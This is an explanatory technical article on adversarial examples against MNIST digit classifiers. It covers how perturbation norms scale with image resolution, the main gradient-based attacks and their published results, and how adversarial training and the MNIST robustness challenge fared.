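# Adversarial Vulnerability of MNIST Digit Classifiers and the Role of Image Resolution

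## What does it mean to fool an MNIST classifier, and how is a perturbation measured at different resolutions?

MNIST is a dataset of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Researchers have used it since the mid-1990s to train and compare programs that recognise them. The better programs, most of them neural networks, label more than 99% of the test images correctly. Yet small, deliberate changes to the pixels can make them mislabel an image. For example, a 3 that people still read as a 3 may be labelled an 8. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example.

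MNIST images are only 28 pixels on a side, and a classifier's vulnerability may depend on that resolution. Sharper images might make the classifier harder to fool, but more pixels might also give an attacker more places to interfere. The answer depends partly on what "more pixels" means and partly on how one measures a change to the image. If the measure is chosen carelessly, the same experiment can appear to support either conclusion.

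### The dataset

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected the MNIST digits from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they mixed the two groups because the employees' digits were much cleaner, and that they used different writers for the training and test images. The training set has 60,000 images and the test set 10,000. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, and each pixel holds a whole number from 0 to 255 (full ink). Researchers usually divide these values by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, which all perturbation sizes below use.

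NIST's original scans were 128 by 128 pixels, with each pixel either black or white. The makers of MNIST shrank every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions, which produced grey levels along the edges of the strokes. They then placed the box in a 28 by 28 field so that the ink's centre of mass was in the middle. The box covers 400 of the field's 784 pixels, and the other 384 are blank margin.

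No full record survives of the exact steps used to make MNIST. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them closely enough to trace each MNIST digit back to its scan. They found that the makers had treated small scans differently, doubling their resolution before shrinking them to 20 by 20 pixels. They also rebuilt 50,000 test digits that the makers had prepared but never distributed. A version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the rebuilt ones, so results on the official test set slightly overstate classifiers' accuracy.

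### What a classifier does with one image

To a classifier, a digit is a list x of 784 numbers, or equivalently a point in a cube with 784 dimensions. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces ten numbers, one per digit, called logits. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

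$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier labels an image x with the digit i that has the largest logit F(x)ᵢ. It assigns a label to every point of the cube, including images of random specks that show no digit. The label changes when another logit becomes the largest, so an attacker only has to move the image across the nearest boundary between two labels.

### Adversarial examples and their size

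In the formal definition from *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), an image x of true class c has an ε-adversarial example if some image x̂ with valid pixel values lies within distance ε of x and the classifier gives x̂ a label other than c. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

The definition compares the new label with the true label of the original image. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino et al., 2026) lists two alternatives, which compare the new label with either the classifier's label for the original image or the true label of the changed image. The three comparisons nearly always give the same result for an accurate classifier and a small perturbation, but they differ when the perturbation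 changes the digit itself. If an attacker adds enough ink to turn a 1 into a real 7, a classifier that labels the result 7 is correct, but the formal definition counts it as fooled.

So the definition is only as good as its notion of distance. Nearly all work on MNIST uses the ℓp norms. For a perturbation δ, the list of changes to the pixels,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

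with two special cases: ℓ0 counts the pixels that change, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. A toy image of four pixels is enough to show how the measures differ. One attacker changes two pixels strongly, by 0.3 and −0.4, and another changes all four by 0.25.

| Measure | Meaning | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | pixels changed | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
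| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| MSE | squared ℓ2 norm divided by number of pixels | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The two perturbations are equally large in ℓ2, but the first is smaller in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the second is smaller in ℓ∞. A statement about robustness therefore means little unless the norm is specified, and robustness in one norm need not carry over to another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model which resists changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner note that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly.

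The last row, mean squared error (MSE), is one of the distances in the attack library *Foolbox* (2017). It is easy to confuse with ℓ2. Carlini and Wagner call ℓ2 "root-mean-square" distance, although their formula does not divide by the number of pixels. Confusing the two is harmless at a fixed image size, because they always rank perturbations in the same order, but not when comparing perturbations across image sizes.

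The digits that Yadav and Bottou reconstructed differ from the MNIST originals by a median ℓ2 distance of about 0.034, and networks perform equally well on both. At the other extreme, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, which defeats every classifier. Below that limit, a classifier should arguably still answer correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still easily read the digits after changes of 0.25 per pixel.

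### How attackers find a perturbation

The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a network with weights θ gives a low probability to the correct label y of an image x. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker who knows the network can instead compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and change the image to raise the loss.

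The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) checks whether making each pixel lighter or darker raises the loss, then moves the pixel by ε in that direction. In practice, the attacker also clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the gradient over four pixels is (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and ε is 0.1. FGSM changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0), and to a first approximation the loss rises by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. These changes all add to the loss, whereas the effects of random changes of the same size would partly cancel. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no perturbation within the same ℓ∞ limit could raise it more. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*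 (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) gives the counterpart for the ℓ2 norm, where the best first-order step follows the gradient itself rather than its signs.

The loss of a deep network bends, however, and the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each:

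$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces any image outside the budget with the nearest one inside. For an ℓ∞ budget, this only requires clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on MNIST, with 40 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point inside the budget. These steps can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, but not from one edge to the other, which is one reason to run the attack longer or restart it from several points.

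FGSM and PGD search for the most damaging image within a fixed budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An early minimum-norm attack minimised a weighted sum of the squared ℓ2 distance and a loss for the attacker's chosen wrong label, and searched for the weight that gave the closest adversarial example. Minimum-norm attacks produce a distance for every image. These distances give the robust accuracy, which is the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, at any budget without rerunning the attack.

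Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For the inner maximum, the attacker finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and for the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep that loss small on average over images. For each batch of digits, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed digits with their correct labels. Forty PGD steps per batch make this take about forty times as much computation as ordinary training. The earlier version by Goodfellow and colleagues took much less because it used a single FGSM step. It gave the clean and the perturbed image equal weight in the loss.

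### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, since anyone can feed it the altered image and check the label. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the attack may miss the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier and find only a larger one. Suppose the smallest has ℓ2 norm 0.9 and the attack finds one of norm 2.0. At a budget of 1.5, the evaluator will wrongly record the image as robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a high value may reflect, as Scionis and colleagues put it, "a strong defense or simply a weak attack".

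Defensive distillation, the standard cautionary case, trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks, one each for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Distillation had blocked the earlier attacks without removing the adversarial examples. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that robustness was still overestimated for 13 defences published after detailed evaluation guidelines had appeared.

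An attack's measured strength can depend on the software library that implements it. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of all attacks in their benchmark. APGD, a refinement of PGD, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. A network's measured accuracy also depends on the attack used. On MNIST, at the same perturbation budget, one of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept 95.6% accuracy against FGSM and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

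Evaluators can check whether an attack is strong enough for its failure to count as evidence of robustness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defended network so that it must have adversarial examples, then running the original attack on it. If the attack finds none there, its failure on the real network is not evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient methods would not find perturbations with much higher loss, though the authors concede that isolated points with higher loss may exist. Only a mathematical proof that covers every perturbation in the budget can establish that none of them fools the network. The share of test images with such a proof, called certified accuracy, is a lower bound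 on the true robust accuracy.

### Three ways to get more pixels

People use "higher resolution" for three different operations.

Copying or interpolating pixels makes the image larger without adding information. Shafahi and colleagues replaced each MNIST pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels and called the result b-MNIST. The images are 56 by 56 pixels when b = 2 and 112 by 112 when b = 4. Keeping one pixel from each block recovers the original exactly. Interpolation smooths edges by blending neighbouring values, but the original pixels still determine every new value.

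Padding surrounds the digit with a blank border. The number of pixels grows while the digit keeps its size and its coarseness.

Real added detail has to come from a finer scan or photograph, which records features that cannot be computed from the small version, such as the exact outline of a stroke. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues object to pixel copying because it adds no such detail. They shrank large photographs and other large images to several sizes, so that each larger version holds detail that the smaller ones lack.

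MNIST's makers shrank the 128 by 128 NIST scans, which discarded real detail. They also enlarged the small scans before shrinking them, and padded the 20 by 20 box to 28 by 28. A 112 by 112 b-MNIST digit has nearly as many pixels as the original NIST scan, but it contains only the detail that survived in the 20 by 20 box.

### How the measures change with image size

When every pixel becomes a b by b block, a perturbation of the small image has an exact copy on the large one, in which each change δᵢ appears b² times. The rest is arithmetic. The number of changed pixels and the sum of absolute changes both grow by b², so ℓ0 and ℓ1 do too. The sum of squares also grows by b², and ℓ2, its square root, grows by b. The largest change stays the same. So does MSE, because the sum of squares and the number of pixels grow by the same factor. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives these values:

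| | 28 × 28 | 56 × 56 | 112 × 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (d) | 784 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| ℓ0 | 784 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| ℓ1 | 78.4 | 313.6 | 1,254.4 |
| ℓ2 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MSE | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The three perturbations look like the same uniform shift in grey. The digit's ℓ2 norm also doubles when the resolution rises from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set budgets using the general rule that, for a fixed typical change per pixel, the ℓp norm grows as d^(1/p). The ℓp budget should therefore grow at the same rate.

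An ℓ2 budget of 2.8 sets a different test at each image size. Spread evenly, it allows a change of 0.1 per pixel at 28 by 28, 0.05 at 56 by 56 and 0.025 at 112 by 112. Choosing ℓ2 or mean squared error (MSE) as the measure can therefore change which network appears more robust. Suppose an attacker needs an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 to fool one network on the 28 by 28 digits and 4.2 to fool another on the 56 by 56 digits. The second network is 1.5 times as robust by ℓ2 but less robust by MSE, because the MSE needed to fool it is about 0.0056, compared with 0.01 for the first.

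An attack's step length or number of steps has to increase with its budget. If an ℓ2 attack keeps both fixed while the budget rises fourfold, it may never reach the edge of the budget, and the network will look more robust on the large images than it is. The attacker also has more freedom on larger images because the pixels within a block can change independently. At 56 by 56, there are 3,136 values to choose, while a perturbation copied from the 28 by 28 image uses only 784. The scaling rules convert budgets between image sizes, but whether a given network is easier to fool at the larger size has to be tested by experiment.

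Interpolation follows the rules above only roughly, because blending neighbouring pixels weakens a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel. Padding a digit from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 leaves all the ℓp norms of an existing perturbation unchanged but cuts its MSE to a quarter, since the same sum of squares is divided by four times as many pixels. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can also change the 2,352 added border pixels. When the larger image contains real extra detail, there is no exact conversion, because a perturbation of the fine image may have no counterpart on the coarse one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compare perturbation sizes by MSE, which amounts to holding the typical change per pixel fixed.

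## How easily are ordinarily trained MNIST classifiers fooled?

An attacker who knows the weights of an ordinarily trained MNIST network can make it misread almost every test digit. The change needed usually has an ℓ2 norm between a tenth and a fifth of the digit's norm. The best-known attacks date from 2013 to 2017, and measurements on undefended networks in 2026 are consistent with their results.

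For scale, a typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 norm of about 9.4, since pixel values have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31. Roughly 150 of its 784 pixels contain ink, and the most heavily inked have values close to 1. Two digits of different classes are typically a little over 10 apart in ℓ2. (They would be about 13 apart if their strokes never overlapped.) They are nearly 1 apart in ℓ∞, because at least one pixel has full ink in one digit and none in the other.

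### The attacks of 2013 to 2017

Researchers usually trace this line of work to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), which searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would make a network give a digit a chosen wrong label. One network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, misclassified only 1.64% of unaltered test digits. Perturbations with an average root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 per pixel, or an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6 over a 28×28 image, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, although larger, caused no errors.

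The distortion needed to fool a classifier varies from one training run to another. Szegedy and colleagues measured 0.065 per pixel on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeats the attack on a network with the same layer sizes and reports 0.089.

An attacker does not always need the network's exact weights. Szegedy and colleagues split the training set in two and trained a network on each half. Adversarial examples made for the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

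In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which sacrifices precision for speed. A single step at ε = 0.25 raised a linear softmax classifier's error to 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, reached 89.4% error and gave its answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. These perturbations are large, however, because changing every pixel by 0.25 produces an ℓ2 norm of up to 7, about three quarters of the digit's own.

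The saliency-map attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) makes large changes to a small number of pixels. At each step, it uses the network's derivatives to pick the pair of pixels that most favours the target label over the others, and sets both to full ink. The experimenters tried to make a LeNet network misclassify each of 30,000 digits as each of the nine other digits. They succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts, changing 32 pixels on average. Erasing ink instead of adding it worked in 64.7% of cases. It was hard to make the network misclassify a 0, 2 or 8, or to make it classify another digit as a 1 or 7.

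*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) returned to finding the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. Its method treats the network as linear near the current image, so the boundaries between labels become flat planes. It moves the image to the nearest plane, recomputes the planes there and repeats until the label changes, usually within three rounds. The average perturbation was 20% of the digit's norm for a LeNet network and 11% for a fully connected one. FGSM needed perturbations as large as the digit itself to fool the same LeNet on 90% of images, so measuring robustness with FGSM alone would have overestimated it fivefold.

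Carlini and Wagner then fooled a convolutional network with 99.5% accuracy using even smaller changes. Their attacks succeeded on all of the first 1,000 test digits. When the attacker could pick the easiest wrong label, the mean perturbation was 8.5 pixels in ℓ0, 1.36 in ℓ2 or 0.13 in ℓ∞. For an average target label, the means rose to 16 pixels, 1.76 and 0.16. On the same network, the saliency-map attack needed at least 45 pixels for an average target.

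In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest perturbations that fool a very small network, with 24 neurons in each layer and 97% accuracy. They used a verification program, Reluplex, which either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. In the 38 of 90 ℓ∞ cases where the program finished, the smallest perturbation averaged 0.038, compared with 0.042 for Carlini and Wagner's method. That method was therefore close to optimal on average, although in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. At the time, such proofs were feasible only for networks with a few hundred neurons, and the gap may be larger on bigger networks.

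### Where undefended networks stand

Accuracy falls quickly as the perturbation budget grows. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports the accuracy of a plain MNIST model under several strong attacks. The best attack reduced accuracy to 74.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, 40.4% at 0.07 and 2.4% at 0.11. In ℓ2, perturbations with a norm just under 1 were enough to fool the model on half of the digits.

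In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small convolutional network for two passes through the data and reached 98.63% accuracy. Under projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps, accuracy fell to 75.14% at ε = 0.10, 32.47% at 0.15, 6.02% at 0.20 and 0.41% at 0.30. Under FGSM, it fell to 1.72% at ε = 0.30. The PGD figure at 0.30 may slightly overstate the network's robustness, because 20 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by only 0.2 from its random starting point. A larger and more accurate network was no more robust. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that it reached 99.36% accuracy on clean digits and 0.29% under PGD with 50 steps.

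The table collects the main results. Its fifth column divides each perturbation by the norm of a typical digit, which is 150 pixels for ℓ0, 9.4 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ∞. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ shares would be about the same or slightly smaller if measured against the distance between digits of different classes. Rows marked "mean" come from attacks that look for the smallest perturbation for each image. Carlini and Wagner's rows are for an average target label.

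| Norm | Source | Network | Perturbation | Share of digit's norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* | LeNet | 32 pixels (mean) | 21% | 97.1% of attempts succeed |
| ℓ0 | Carlini and Wagner | convolutional | 16 pixels (mean) | 11% | all succeed |
| ℓ2 | Szegedy and colleagues | two hidden layers | 1.6 (mean) | 17% | 0% accuracy |
| ℓ2 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | fully connected | 1.0 (mean) | 11% | smallest change found |
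| ℓ2 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | LeNet | 1.9 (mean) | 20% | smallest change found |
| ℓ2 | Carlini and Wagner | convolutional | 1.76 (mean) | 19% | all succeed |
| ℓ2 | *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* | plain model | 1.0 (budget) | 11% | 46.2% accuracy |
| ℓ∞ | Goodfellow and colleagues | linear softmax | 0.25 (budget) | 25% | 0.1% accuracy |
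| ℓ∞ | Goodfellow and colleagues | maxout | 0.25 (budget) | 25% | 10.6% accuracy |
| ℓ∞ | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | LeNet | 0.10 (mean) | 10% | smallest change found |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini and Wagner | convolutional | 0.16 (mean) | 16% | all succeed |
| ℓ∞ | *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* | plain model | 0.11 (budget) | 11% | 2.4% accuracy |
| ℓ∞ | Hummel and colleagues | small convolutional | 0.10 (budget) | 10% | 75.1% accuracy |
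| ℓ∞ | Hummel and colleagues | small convolutional | 0.30 (budget) | 30% | 0.4% accuracy |

Undefended networks clearly differ in how easily they are fooled. At an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.1, the 2026 network kept three quarters of its accuracy, while the 2019 model lost nearly all of it. A difference in attack strength probably does not explain this gap, since a single run of PGD was enough to cut the 2019 model's accuracy to 16.5% at 0.09. Architecture and training details evidently affect robustness even in networks not designed for it. Still, none of these networks keeps useful accuracy at 0.3, the budget on which work on defended models has focused.

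### What the altered digits look like

People can generally still read the altered digits. For the saliency-map attack, the experimenters tested this with volunteers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The volunteers read 95.3% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly. They read about 90% correctly when the attack had changed up to 112 pixels (14.29% of the image), and 71% when it had changed more. The average successful attack changed only 4%. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* concludes that people cannot perceive the perturbations, but the experiment only tested whether volunteers could identify the digits. The alterations themselves are easy to spot, because they can be a few dozen pixels of solid ink.

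Carlini and Wagner describe their ℓ0 changes as noticeable, but they judged nearly all of their ℓ2 examples and most of their ℓ∞ examples indistinguishable from the originals. The main exception for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ was a 7 altered to be classified as a 6.

An altered image need not look like the digit it is classified as. Carlini and Wagner started from a completely black image and searched for the smallest change that made the network classify it as each digit. None of the resulting images was recognisable as its target digit. The weaker saliency-map attack had produced a recognisable 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the same experiment.

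In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained a linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s. The perturbation that fooled it was plainly visible and looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, which a person can interpret. Making the classifier mislabel 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6, about half that of a typical digit.

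### Linear, shallow and convolutional networks

The MNIST results do not show that deeper networks are more fragile. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a ten-class linear classifier with perturbations whose average ℓ2 norm was 1.7, almost the same as for their networks with two hidden layers, although the linear classifier made more than four times as many errors on clean digits. A heavy penalty on large weights raised the average norm to 3.9 but also raised the error rate to 20%. In the DeepFool experiments, fooling the convolutional LeNet required perturbations nearly twice as large as fooling the fully connected network.

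Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested whether adversarial images are isolated points or fill whole regions, comparing a logistic regression classifier (about 7.5% error) with a convolutional network (0.8% error). For each classifier, they took 125 correctly labelled digits and made an adversarial version of each. They then added Gaussian noise to the original and adversarial versions, 100 times at each noise level, and recorded the classifier's labels. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial distortion.

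The original digits were very stable under added noise. The adversarial images were less stable, but moving all of them out of the adversarial region took noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had put them there, so they were not isolated points. Compared with the other classifier, logistic regression returned more of the adversarial images to the correct label under weak noise but left more of them mislabelled under strong noise.

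Tabacof and Valle conclude that the shallow classifier, logistic regression, seems more robust than the convolutional network, but the distortion sizes they report give this little support. The standard deviation of the distortion averaged 18 grey levels out of 255 for logistic regression and 23 for the convolutional network, with a wide spread in both cases. If anything, the attacker had to change the image more to fool the convolutional network.

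Geometry explains much of the original digits' stability under noise. Noise is spread over 784 directions, and only one of them leads straight to the nearest decision boundary. Noise with the same ℓ2 norm as an adversarial perturbation therefore typically moves the image only 1/28 as far in that direction.

MNIST networks are also harder to fool than networks for photographs. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio, 2021) trained 20 networks of each of three architectures on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. Under FGSM, the MNIST networks kept more of their initial accuracy. To fool a LeNet, DeepFool needed a perturbation of 20% of the image's norm on MNIST but only 3% on CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. The two datasets are close in resolution, so most of that gap must come from what the images show and how hard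 they are to classify. A comparison between MNIST and large photographs therefore cannot isolate the effect of resolution.

### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that does depend on the number of pixels. A linear unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, which gives its activation w·x. As in FGSM, the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts it from every pixel with a negative one, so the total change is

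$$w^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. Take weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Each pixel contributes only 0.005, but 784 of them contribute 3.92. If the activation was −2 before the attack, it is now 1.92, and the unit has switched sides. With randomly chosen signs most of the contributions would cancel, leaving a typical change of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14.

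The sum grows with n while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable too, because their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. Their main evidence was the success of FGSM, which treats the loss as linear.

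Tanay and Griffin objected that the activation itself also grows with n. Suppose the 28 by 28 digit becomes 56 by 56 and the weights keep their average size. The attacker's total change to the activation rises from 3.92 to 15.68, but the clean digit's activation also goes from −2 to −8, because it sums over four times as many pixels. The attacker therefore needs the same ε to cancel the activation at both sizes, since 2/(0.05 × 784) and 8/(0.05 × 3,136) both equal 0.051.

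They checked this on their 3s and 7s by enlarging the digits to 200 by 200 pixels with interpolation and adding a little noise at both sizes. The linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation needed to misclassify 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to about 31, nearly in proportion to the image's side length. The perturbations looked equally strong at both sizes.

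Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, makes the same objection but overstates it, with a theorem that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples at all. The proof relies on points arbitrarily far from the decision boundary, but digits cannot lie arbitrarily far away because their pixel values are between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifiers failed on at least 99% of digits at ε = 0.25.

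The objection applies only to the claim about dimension. At a fixed image size, aligned changes still affect the activation about 28 times as much as random ones, which is why networks that withstand random noise fail under attack. The objection also assumes that the activation grows as fast as n, which holds when the new pixels repeat the old ones and the weights keep their pattern. If the products of weights and pixels in a clean image partly cancel, the activation grows more slowly than the change an attacker can cause, and larger images can be easier to attack. For networks with standard initial weights, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later derived that vulnerability grows with the square root of the input dimension d.

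Linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black or entirely white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, and changing its answer required turning the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which also changes the true class. In their view, adversarial examples arise when a boundary separates the classes correctly but is tilted along directions in which the training images hardly vary, so that it runs close to the data. They attribute the strongest cases to overfitting. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also questions the linear account, since some adversarial examples lie where the network is not even locally linear, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

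## How robust have MNIST classifiers been made?

The best networks are now proven to label 98.5% of MNIST test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1. At a budget of 0.3, which leaves ordinary networks with almost no accuracy, the proven figure is 94%. These gains depend on measuring the attack in ℓ∞, and probably also on nearly all MNIST pixels being close to black or white.

### Adversarial training and the MNIST challenge

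Mądry and colleagues set the standard in 2017 with a network of two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it labelled 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. They then trained the same architecture adversarially, using PGD at the same ε. This version labelled 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack.

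Robustness depended heavily on the attack used in training. A network trained on FGSM perturbations scored 99.9% against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD, and its accuracy on clean digits fell to 92.9%. It had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that a single step produces. Robustness also depended on network size. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with 2 and 4 filters, and kept doubling it. Small networks that could learn to classify clean digits gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. They attribute this to the decision boundary, which needs a more complicated shape to avoid a whole box of possible images around each digit than to separate the digits themselves.

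The team then invited others to attack a network of this kind. Entrants to *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) could change every pixel of the 10,000 test digits by up to 0.3. At first the organisers kept the weights secret, so entrants had to craft their perturbations on other networks. The best of these attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. The organisers released the weights in October 2017, and the table gives some of the later results.

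| Attack with access to the weights | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Three years of new attacks after August 2018 fooled the network on only 79 more digits out of 10,000. The challenge closed to submissions in May 2022 with the record at 88.00%. This figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, but the slow decline suggests the true value is not far below it.

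### How the network removes most of the perturbation

The network is small enough to inspect. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter does not compare neighbouring pixels at all. It multiplies one pixel x by a constant α, subtracts a constant β and replaces any negative result with zero, which is the standard ReLU function:

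$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

Every pixel value below β/α therefore gives an output of zero. With α = 5 and β = 2, for example, the threshold is 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3. The filter then computes 5 × 0.3 − 2 = −0.5 and outputs 0, as it did for the clean pixel, so the change does not affect the rest of the network.

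A single filter still passes on changes to inked pixels. If the attacker lowers a full-ink pixel from 1 to 0.7, the filter's output falls from 3 to 1.5. But the output of a second filter with β = 3 falls by the same amount, from 2 to 0.5, so a later layer that subtracts the second output from the first gets 1 both before and after the attack.

| Pixel | Value | ReLU(5x − 2) | ReLU(5x − 3) | Difference |
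|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank, attacked | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ink, clean | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ink, attacked | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Grey, clean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grey, attacked | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blank, attacked with a budget of 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

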